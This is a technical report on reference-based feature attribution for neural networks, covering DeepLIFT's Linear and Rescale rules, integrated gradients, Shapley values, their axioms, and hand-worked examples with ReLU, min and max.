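# Reference-based attribution rules for neural network nonlinearities, including min and max

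## How credit is measured against a reference

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a letter of DNA, a score for how much it raised or lowered the output. The score describes only the model, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against confusing it with the causal effect of changing the feature in the real world.

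Reference-based attribution runs a model on the actual input and on a chosen reference input, then divides the difference between the two outputs among the features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify this comparison by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they consider what would have happened without it. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, an all-black image might represent that absence. The best-known method of this kind is DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

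A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. A typical unit multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph is flat to the left of zero and has slope 1 to the right.

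### Why the gradient misleads

The gradient is the obvious candidate for a score. It is the slope of the output with respect to each input, or how fast the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all these slopes in a single backward pass, which takes very little computation.

But an input's slope doesn't measure how much of the output that input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of two investments, in which capital after ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But if someone had put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first would have supplied $105,000 of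 the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives these contributions. This method is called gradient × input, and it is exact for a linear model.

Networks with ReLUs are not linear, and Shrikumar and colleagues use two tiny ones to show how the recipe breaks.

The first failure is saturation. Take y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with both inputs at 0 in the reference and both at 1 in the actual input. The output rises from 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 to 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. The ReLU is flat at the actual input, so both gradients are zero, and gradient × input gives both inputs a score of zero even though they alone caused the rise. Setting one input at a time back to 0 also gives zero scores, because y stays at 1 while the other input is 1. DeepLIFT uses the whole change from the reference to the actual input. The total inside the ReLU fell by 2, from 1 to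 −1, and the ReLU's output fell by 1, an average of 0.5 per unit of the total. Each input lowered the total by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the rise in y.

Thresholding causes the opposite problem, a score that is too large. Take y = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 12, where y = 2. The slope is 1, so gradient × input gives x a score of 12, six times the output, and assigns −10 to the bias. The score also jumps from 0 at x = 9.99 to 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 2 at x = 12 and 0.01 at x = 10.01.

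Both examples depend on a bias, +1 in one and −10 in the other. This follows from a result by Ancona and colleagues, who proved that gradient × input and the version of DeepLIFT they analyse coincide on a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero reference.

Shrikumar and colleagues suspected, from their tests on handwritten digits, that neither failure was common there. Such failures seem to matter more in language models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied a shortcut that multiplies the gradient at an internal component by the difference between that component's values on two matched inputs. They compared its estimates with the effect of actually swapping the values, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. On the five most influential components, the average error ran from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task.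 For one attention head in GPT-2 (a component that moves information between word positions), the estimate was 4.4 times too weak, which dropped the head from 7th place to 27th. The shortcut compares two inputs but uses a local gradient instead of a slope that spans them.

### The definitions

DeepLIFT's bookkeeping needs five terms.

The *reference* is the comparison input, together with the value that every unit in the network takes when the network runs on it. Only the input is a free choice, and the rest follows from a forward pass. (How to choose well is a question for a later section.)

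The *difference from reference* of a unit x is its actual value minus its reference value: Δx = x − x⁰.

The *contribution* C(x→t) is the part of the output's difference Δt that the method assigns to Δx. It may be negative.

*Completeness* is the requirement that contributions add up:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ→t) = Δt

where the xᵢ are the network's inputs, or any other set of units just sufficient to compute t. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, and in cooperative game theory it is known as efficiency.

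The *multiplier* is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A multiplier is used like a derivative in ordinary backpropagation, but it is calculated over a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. In the saturation example, both inputs have a multiplier of 0.5, while the derivative is 0. In the thresholding example, the multiplier is 2/12, while the derivative is 1.

Multipliers are useful because they can travel backward through a network. Suppose inputs xᵢ feed a layer of units yⱼ, which in turn feed t. DeepLIFT sets

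m(xᵢ→t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t)

and calls this the chain rule for multipliers. Completeness survives the step. Multiply by Δxᵢ, add over the inputs and change the order of summation:

Σᵢ m(xᵢ→t)·Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · [ Σᵢ m(xᵢ→yⱼ)·Δxᵢ ]

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t)·Δyⱼ = Δt

The bracket equals Δyⱼ because the contributions to each yⱼ are complete, and the last equality holds because the contributions of the yⱼ to t are also complete. Repeating the argument layer by layer covers a network of any depth. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) gives the general version for a network whose paths branch and rejoin. The input scores sum to the output's difference if every operation passes back exactly what it receives and the multipliers of a value used in several places are added together once before the pass continues.

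The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, not a theorem as it is for derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule fails in general for finite differences. It does hold along a single chain of one-input units, because the intermediate differences cancel when the ratios are multiplied. The objection matters when several inputs change together, since the scores can then depend on how the network happens to be wired. A later section returns to this problem.

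### The Linear rule

All that remains is a local rule for each kind of unit, meaning a formula for the multipliers between a unit and its immediate inputs. Weighted sums are the easy case. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then

Δy = (b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ) − (b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ⁰) = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ

The Linear rule sets each multiplier to the corresponding weight, m(xᵢ→y) = wᵢ, so xᵢ contributes wᵢΔxᵢ. The bias gets no credit because it is the same in the input and reference runs and cancels in the difference.

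Biases still affect the scores indirectly, because they determine where each total falls on the nonlinearity that follows. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier account of DeepLIFT, gives an example where this matters. A ReLU has the value 2 in the reference and 0 when both inputs are −1, and the network's output drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is zero because the ReLU is off, even though its being off is what lowered the output. DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 between the inputs, one third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂.

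### A two-layer network by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output, with weights chosen to put a threshold and a saturated unit side by side:

a₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and h₁ = ReLU(a₁)

a₂ = 1 − x₁ − x₂, and h₂ = ReLU(a₂)

t = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 5

The reference is (0, 0) and the actual input is (2, 1). Two forward passes give the first three columns of numbers below, and the backward pass gives the last two.

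| Unit | Reference | Actual | Difference | Multiplier to t | Contribution to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| a₁ | −1 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| h₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| t | 2 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The backward pass starts at the bottom of the table, where t has a multiplier of 1 to itself. The Linear rule then sets the multipliers for h₁ and h₂ equal to their weights, 2 and −3.

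Each ReLU has a single input, so its local multiplier is the change in its value divided by the change in its total (the secant slope, which has its own section). This is 3/4 for h₁ and (−1)/(−3) = 1/3 for h₂. The chain rule gives a₁ a multiplier of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and a₂ a multiplier of −3 × 1/3 = −1.

Each input reaches the output along two paths, so its multiplier is a sum of two products. For x₁ it is 1 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.5, and for x₂ it is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 4. Multiplying by the differences, 2 and 1, gives contributions of 5 and 4. They sum to 9, the same total as at every other layer.

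Gradient × input gives each input a score of 4. The total of 8 is close to 9 only because two errors partly offset each other. The method gives the path through h₁ a score of 8 instead of 6, because it doesn't account for the stretch in which a₁ was below the threshold. It also gives the path through h₂ a score of 0 instead of 3.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The output t is the log-probability of a fixed response, and the reference is the prompt with the tokens under study replaced by the model's end-of-sequence token. The backward pass again starts from a multiplier of 1, and a token's score is the sum of multiplier times difference over all the numbers that represent the token.

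Completeness is also a good test for bugs. The documentation of tangermeme, a software library for analysing models of DNA sequences, shows this in *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. With a model that predicts where a protein binds, the scores for one output matched the output difference to within about 0.0000002. For another output, the software treated a nonlinear step as if it were linear, and the gap was between 0.66 and 1.40. Registering that step as nonlinear closed the gap.

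### What completeness leaves open

If the credits do not add up to the required total, something is wrong. Kakati and Puhan call completeness "an accounting property", and satisfying it does not imply that the credit could be divided in only one way.

If a unit has a single input, that input gets credit for the whole change Δy, so the multiplier must be Δy/Δx. In a weighted sum, each input changes the sum by wᵢΔxᵢ regardless of the others, so the Linear rule is hard to dispute. Assigning credit is harder when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, let y = a·b, with a going from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 3. The product rises from 0 to 6, but neither change alone would have moved it. Scores of 6 and 0, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5 are all complete, because each pair sums to 6.

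The saturation example has the same ambiguity, but symmetry hides it. If the actual input is (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), the output still rises from 0 to 1, and either input alone would have been enough. DeepLIFT's linear step divides the credit in proportion to size, giving 0.75 to i₁ and 0.25 to i₂. If two sufficient causes deserve equal credit, each should get 0.5 instead. Both divisions add up to 1, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

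## What would count as a correct split

In the saturation example, integrated gradients gives the proportional split, 0.75 and 0.25, and the Shapley value gives the equal one. Both methods have roots in game theory, where they divide the cost of a shared project among its users. Researchers defend each method by listing properties that any fair division should have, called axioms, and trying to prove that only that method has them all.

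### The axioms

| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output's difference from reference. |
| Zero credit for an unchanged input | An input whose actual value equals its reference value scores 0. |
| Zero credit for an ignored input ("dummy") | If the function is x₁², then x₂ scores 0 whatever its value. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never alters the function, and they have the same reference value and the same actual value, they score the same. |
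| Linearity | The scores for 2f + 3g are twice the scores for f plus three times the scores for g. |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the actual input changes the scores only slightly. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. |

Sundararajan and colleagues brought most of these into research on neural networks from the economics of cost sharing. Linearity matters for a model that averages several other models, because its scores should then be the average of theirs. Continuity rules out jumps like the one that gradient × input makes in the thresholding example. The case for implementation invariance is that training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which ones it happened to find. (DeepLIFT breaks this axiom, as a later section proves.)

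Completeness doesn't imply the rule about unchanged inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argue from completeness that if only one input differs from the reference and the output changes, that input must get a nonzero score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this doesn't follow for every complete method. A method could assign the entire change in output to an unchanged input and still satisfy completeness.

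### The two formulas

To compute Shapley values, start at the reference and switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Write v(S) for the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. With n inputs,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

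where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders:

φ₁ = ½ [ f(x₁, x₂⁰) − f(x₁⁰, x₂⁰) ] + ½ [ f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁⁰, x₂) ]

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley, because other versions treat a missing input differently. One popular alternative replaces v(S) with the model's average output over data points that match the actual input on S, which can violate the dummy axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and the alternative still gave those seven nonzero scores. In this report, "Shapley value" means the version with a reference.

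Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together, along the straight line from reference to actual input. When they have covered a fraction t of the way, each input stands at xᵢ⁰ + tΔxᵢ, and

IGᵢ = Δxᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x⁰ + tΔx) dt

The integral is the average slope along the line, so it acts as a multiplier. Completeness holds because multiplying each input's slope by its Δxᵢ and adding the results gives the rate at which f changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change in f. Game theorists call this the Aumann–Shapley method. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the total change in f.

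### min and max by hand

Take the reference (0, 0) and the actual input (3, 5).

For the minimum, switching x₁ first leaves the output at min(3, 0) = 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 3. In the other order, x₂ adds 0 and x₁ adds 3. Each input's average contribution is 1.5. For the maximum, x₁ adds 3 if it is switched first and 0 if second, while x₂ adds 5 if first and 2 if second. The average contributions are 1.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂.

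The line for integrated gradients runs through the points (3t, 5t). At every point after the start, x₁ is the smaller input, so min has slope 1 in x₁ and slope 0 in x₂, and the scores are 3 and 0. For max the slopes are reversed, so the scores are 0 and 5.

The table also includes gradient × input and one-at-a-time removal, which Ancona and colleagues call Occlusion-1. Removal resets one input to its reference value and measures the drop in output.

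| Method | min(3, 5): x₁, x₂ | Total (should be 3) | max(3, 5): x₁, x₂ | Total (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 1.5, 3.5 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| One-at-a-time removal | 3, 3 | 6 | 0, 2 | 2 |

Removing one input at a time counts the credit for min twice, because removing either input removes the whole output. It gives too little credit for max, because the remaining input still produces at least part of the output. Adding one input at a time to the reference gives too little credit for min, with scores of 0 and 0, and too much for max, with scores of 3 and 5. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the scores from adding and removing.

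Gradient × input matches integrated gradients here only because the reference is zero and the line from reference to input never crosses the kink. If the reference is (4, 0) instead, min still starts at 0, but x₂ starts as the smaller input and reaches x₁ two thirds of the way along the line, where both equal 10/3. Integrated gradients attributes the rise of 3.33 up to that point to x₂, and the fall of 0.33 over the last third to x₁. The Shapley values are 3.5 for x₂ and −0.5 for x₁. Multiplying the final gradient by the differences from reference gives 0 for x₂ and −1 for x₁, which sum to −1 when the total change is 3.

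### Corners and the diagonal

The two methods give different splits because they depend on different parts of the function. With two inputs, the possible values form a rectangle with the reference at one corner and the actual input at the opposite one. The Shapley value uses only the function's values at the corners, where each input is at either its reference value or its actual value. Integrated gradients uses only the function's slopes along the diagonal from the reference to the actual input.

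The functions x₁·x₂ and min(x₁, x₂) are identical on inputs of 0 and 1, where both are 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. The Shapley value therefore gives each input 0.5 in both cases. But the functions differ inside the square. At (0.5, 0.5), the product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.5. Integrated gradients gives each input 0.5 for the product but gives no answer for the minimum. The next subsection explains why.

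The function x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ has the same corner values but is more lopsided. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use it in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* to argue against the Shapley value, with each input rising by 2. The Shapley value again splits the credit equally, which they call naive for a function that multiplies by x₁ a hundred times and by x₂ once. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101. One point in favour of the equal split is that the output is zero if either input stays at zero, whatever the exponents.

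Integrated gradients can also fail to distinguish different functions. Along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 5), min(x₁, x₂) behaves exactly like the function x₁, so both functions get scores of 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, even though only min(x₁, x₂) involves x₂. The Shapley value distinguishes them because it also uses the corner (3, 0), where min(x₁, x₂) is 0 and x₁ is 3.

Sundararajan and Najmi connect Shapley values to integrated gradients by cutting each input's change into m equal steps, treating every step as a separate player, and adding up the Shapley values of each input's steps. With m = 1 this gives the ordinary Shapley value. As m grows, almost all the random orders stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, and for a smooth function the result approaches integrated gradients. On min(3, 5), cutting each change into two steps leaves six possible orders, and averaging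 over them gives x₁ a score of 1.83 and x₂ a score of 1.17. These scores lie between the ordinary Shapley values, (1.5, 1.5), and integrated gradients, (3, 0).

### Ties

When the actual input is (3, 3), every point on the line has x₁ = x₂, where min has a kink. Raising x₁ alone leaves min unchanged, while lowering it lowers min at the same rate, so min has no single slope in x₁. The gradient is undefined along the whole line, and so are the integrated gradients.

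Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, trace this to a gap in the original proof of completeness. That proof assumed that the function has a gradient almost everywhere. max(x, y) meets this condition because it lacks a gradient only on the line x = y, which has no area, but the path can run along that line. They prove completeness under the stricter condition that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

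At the tie, completeness and symmetry together allow only one answer, 1.5 each. Smoothing the kink gives the same split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, and prove that the smoothed network's scores approach the original's as the rounding gets sharper, provided that the line stays off the kinks for almost all of its length. The tied line does not meet this condition, but a min built from softplus has slopes of ½ and ½ all along it, however sharp the rounding, so each input still gets 1.5.

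Filling the hole this way doesn't make the scores continuous. Integrated gradients gives 2.99 and 0 at (2.99, 3), but 0 and 3 at (3.01, 3). The Shapley values there are 1.495 each and 1.5 each. Shapley values can't jump if the function is continuous, because they are sums of a fixed number of its values. Lundstrom and colleagues give a more extreme example, the distance |x₁ − x₂| near (1, 1). The output there is almost 0, but x₁ scores −1 if x₂ is slightly larger and +1 if it is slightly smaller. They also prove that such jumps can't happen when the gradient changes at a limited rate, so the problem is specific to functions with kinks, such as ReLU and max.

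Exact ties can easily occur. If a patch of an image and its reference are both evenly coloured, a maximum over neighbouring pixels in the patch ties along the whole line between them. A program then has to pick a slope by convention. Suppose it takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0. If the network computes max as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the scores at (3, 3) are 0 and 3. If it uses ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, they are 3 and 0. Both formulas compute the same function, but the scores violate symmetry and implementation invariance.

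### The uniqueness theorems

When each player can only be present or absent, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sketches the proof, which builds on "unanimity games", whose value is 1 if everyone in some group is present and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside the group score 0 by the dummy axiom, and the members split the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so by linearity its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For max(3, 5) the sum is 3 times the game for x₁ alone, plus 5 times the game for x₂ alone, minus 3 times the game for the pair. This gives x₁ a score of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, as before.

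Some theorems replace linearity with consistency, which roughly means that an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input's effects grow. The paper that introduced SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-based methods, claimed that symmetry was then unnecessary. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with the product x₁·x₂·x₃, where the inputs go from all zeros to all ones. Always switching the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives them scores of 0, 0 and 1, and this fixed-order method meets every remaining condition. The uniqueness theorem in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) still assumes restricted forms of symmetry and consistency, along with completeness and zero credit for missing inputs.

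None of this decides between the Shapley value and integrated gradients, because a network's inputs can take intermediate values. Both methods satisfy all four of the classical axioms in that setting, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many others do too. Symmetry is no help with min(3, 5), since it applies only when the two inputs have equal values. So their theorems need further axioms. One is indifference to units: converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, must leave the scores alone. Both methods pass that. The axioms that separate them are these:

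- *Demand monotonicity* singles out the Shapley value. If the output never falls as an input rises, then raising that input must never lower its score.
- *Proportionality* singles out integrated gradients. If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the reference is zero, then the scores must be proportional to the inputs.

Each method fails the axiom that the other satisfies. If x₂ stays at 5 and x₁ rises from 4.9 to 5.1, the minimum rises, but x₁'s score under integrated gradients falls from 4.9 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 2.45 to 2.5. For proportionality, Sundararajan and Najmi use (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), which equals 216. Integrated gradients splits this into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Integrated gradients also gives the proportional split in the saturation example, because that function too depends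 only on a sum.

Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier given a different argument for integrated gradients. They claimed that only *path methods*, which integrate the gradient along some path from the reference to the actual input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims turned out to need correction.

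Lundstrom and colleagues found that the first claim relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where costs never fall as demands rise and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition is guaranteed for networks. Their counterexample is x₁·x₂ with reference (0, 0) and actual input (1, 0), using a path that detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1, although x₂ ends where it began and the output hasn't changed. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but it isn't an average over paths on which every input moves in one direction only, as the theorem requires. They fixed this by adding an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that if the output never falls as inputs move from reference to actual value, no score may be negative. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, this axiom restricts the choice to averages over one-directional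 paths. The Shapley value is the average over the n! paths along the edges of the box, and integrated gradients uses only the diagonal. The axiom also closes the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's theorems.

The symmetry claim fails because the axiom constrains the path only when two inputs share both their reference and their actual values. Lerma and Lucas built a family of paths that is straight in those cases and curved in others. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it, but it refutes the claim that only the straight path satisfies the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore the result by also requiring that attributions not depend on the inputs' units, which forces every path to be a stretched copy of the one from all zeros to all ones. Symmetry applies to every pair of inputs on that path, so it must be straight.

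Integrated gradients can also be proved unique without assuming a path. One proof assumes linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, indifference to units and proportionality. Another replaces the last two with dummy and *symmetric monotonicity*, which compares multipliers across functions. If f is never steeper in input i than g is in input j, then i's multiplier in f must not exceed j's multiplier in g. For example, the slope of x₁·x₂² in x₁ and the slope of x₂³/3 in x₂ are both x₂², so the corresponding multipliers must be equal at (1, 1) with a zero reference. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 for both, whereas the Shapley value gives 1/2 for the first and 1/3 for the second.

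These results extend to networks with ReLU and max, but only where integrated gradients is defined, so they don't cover a tied minimum.

### The case for each side

Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit for min(3, 5). The argument for this is that x₁ is the bottleneck, since slightly increasing x₂ at any point on the path from the reference would not change the minimum. The argument against it is that the minimum would have stayed at 0 without x₂. Shrikumar and colleagues object that giving one input all the credit obscures that both matter. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, discuss the similar case of min(1, 3) and concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

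Sundararajan and Najmi don't choose either, and their example contains an error. For min(5, 1) they print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, reasoning that x₂ pulls the minimum down, but their own formula gives 0.5 for each input. The printed values add up to 1, so they satisfy completeness, but they violate non-decreasing positivity because raising an input from zero can never lower a minimum.

Other arguments are practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so exact Shapley values are impractical to compute, and sampling even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Most of those runs use strange images, with some pixels from the photograph and the rest black. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that the network's behaviour on such images could distort the scores. Integrated gradients uses points on the straight line from the black image to the photograph, which are darker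 copies of the photograph. But it needs a gradient, so it can't explain models built from decision trees.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any method is best in every setting, and treat the axioms as a guide to where each method fits. Proportionality makes sense if the inputs are interchangeable amounts of the same thing, like dollars from several investors in one fund, but it is harder to justify when the inputs have different functions.

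Exact Shapley values are also much easier to compute for one unit than for a whole network. A two-input min or max needs only four evaluations, one for each combination of actual and reference inputs, so the amount of computation is no longer an objection. A local rule can therefore use either standard, although exact Shapley splits at every unit don't generally combine into the Shapley values of the network.

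## The Rescale rule for units with one input

When a unit has only one input, the choice between the Shapley value and integrated gradients disappears, because completeness alone gives that input the whole change in output. For y = f(x), the multiplier is therefore:

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx = [f(x) − f(x⁰)] / (x − x⁰)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. They apply it to ReLU, the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and tanh. The sigmoid and tanh are both S-shaped, but the sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. On the graph of f, the multiplier is the slope of the secant, the straight line through the reference point and the actual point. It also equals the average of f's derivative between the two points.

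The rule looks beyond dispute. But x is nearly always a weighted sum of other values, and the multiplier passes back to all of them. If z = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and y = f(z), the chain rule for multipliers gives

C(xᵢ→y) = wᵢΔxᵢ · Δy/Δz

The Rescale rule gives every term in the sum the same factor, whether the term raised or lowered the total. This choice about how to divide credit causes the rule's problem with min.

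### Two units by hand

Suppose a ReLU's total moves from −2 to 6 because x₁ adds 10 and x₂ subtracts 2. The output rises from 0 to 6, so the multiplier is 6/8 = 0.75, and the contributions are 7.5 and −1.5, which add up to 6. The multiplier is the share of the interval from −2 to 6 that lies above zero, where the ReLU has slope 1. If both totals are positive, the multiplier is 1, and if both are negative, it is 0.

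Suppose a sigmoid's total input moves from 0 to 4, with x₁ adding 3 and x₂ adding 1. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. The multiplier is 0.482/4 = 0.1205, so x₁ contributes 0.3615 and x₂ contributes 0.1205. The sigmoid's slope at 4 is about 0.018, so scores based on that slope would add up to about a seventh of the change in output.

Methods from 2026 still use secant slopes for the smoother functions in newer networks. Kakati and Puhan apply them to softplus, the exponential, and SiLU and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. Liang and colleagues apply them to the SiLU inside the gated layers of language models.

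Sarpong and Commey describe Rescale as a rule for monotone functions, which never change direction. SiLU, defined as z·σ(z), does change direction. As z decreases from 0, SiLU falls to about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises back towards 0. If the total goes from −1 to −4, the output rises from −0.269 to −0.072, and the multiplier is about −0.066. Completeness still holds, but the multiplier reflects only the net change, not the dip in between.

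### When the difference is close to zero

If the input equals its reference value, the formula becomes 0/0. As x approaches x⁰, the secant slope approaches the derivative at x⁰, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient when x is close to x⁰, which also avoids dividing by a tiny number. The default tolerance for closeness is 10⁻¹⁰ in Captum's *DeepLift*, an implementation for the PyTorch library, and 10⁻⁷ in PyHealth, a library for medical prediction models.

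The fallback multiplier m matters because a unit's inputs can change while their total stays the same. If x₁ adds 10 to the total and x₂ subtracts 10, their scores are 10m and −10m. These sum to zero for any m, so a completeness check can't detect a wrong value.

Kakati and Puhan confirmed this by deliberately putting a wrong SiLU derivative into their code for the case Δx = 0. The contributions still added up to the change in output. They detected the error with a second test, in which they moved the reference very close to the input and checked whether the multipliers approached the ordinary gradient.

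Rounding can also cause errors. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) compared their software with other implementations on 1,600 small, untrained networks. Most Rescale scores agreed to within 10⁻⁶, but a few differed by as much as 10⁻³. All the differences above 10⁻⁶ came from networks with tanh, and they attribute these to saturation. Where tanh is almost flat, two of its outputs share most of their digits, so their difference is mainly rounding error.

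### Backpropagation with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues prove that Rescale differs from ordinary backpropagation in only one ingredient. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) at the nonlinearities along it. Replacing f′(z) with some other quantity g(z) gives a modified gradient:

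Σ over paths [ product of weights × product of g(z) ]

If g is the secant slope, multiplying this modified gradient by Δxᵢ gives exactly the Rescale scores, because the chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the one for derivatives. The Linear rule's multipliers are the weights, which are also the derivatives of a weighted sum, so the Rescale calculation differs from the ordinary gradient calculation only at the nonlinearities.

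A similar result covers layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older family of backward methods that divide the output value itself instead of a difference. In the version called ε-LRP, a unit with total z passes the fraction wᵢxᵢ/z of its credit to input i. (A small number ε in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the proof neglects it.) At the output unit, the amount to divide is f(z), so input i receives

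f(z) · wᵢxᵢ/z = [f(z)/z] · wᵢ · xᵢ

This is gradient × input with f(z)/z in place of the slope. The xᵢ on the right is the output of a unit in the layer below, so the same step applies to that unit, and so on down to the network's inputs.

The table compares the three slopes on three units.

| Method | Slope at each nonlinearity | ReLU, −2 to 6 | Tanh, 0 to 2 | Sigmoid, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
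| Gradient × input | f′(z) | 1 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | 1 | 0.482 | 0.246 |
| Rescale | Δy/Δz | 0.75 | 0.482 | 0.121 |

ε-LRP is the same as gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, because f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when a ReLU is on and both 0 when it is off.

ε-LRP and Rescale agree on the tanh unit because its reference total is 0 and tanh(0) = 0. The same thing happens at every unit if the network has no biases, the reference is all zeros, and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0. The two methods then give identical scores. If the nonlinearities are also ReLUs, gradient × input joins them. Koenen and Wright state this three-way agreement for any function that passes through the origin, but the tanh column shows that this is too broad.

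For the sigmoid, f(0) is 0.5, so f(z)/z can become very large near zero. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores on digit-recognition networks with sigmoid or softplus units, and they suspect this is why. A secant slope is an average of the function's slopes between two points, so it can't exceed the steepest of them.

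The propositions also make Rescale easy to program. Deep-learning software lets a programmer override the slope of a chosen function and leave the rest of backpropagation alone. But the overrides can miss a nonlinear step. Captum attaches its overrides to the network's layers, which misses operations that the code calls directly, such as squaring a value, so Captum handles those separately. PyHealth overrides only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and uses the ordinary gradient elsewhere. If a value goes from 1 to 3 and the network squares it, the ordinary gradient gives a contribution of 6 × 2 = 12, although the square rose by only 8.

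### One step instead of an integral

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network along a line, whereas Rescale averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a paper on explaining vision models, presents Rescale as a single-point alternative to the integral that takes little computation. Rescale needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

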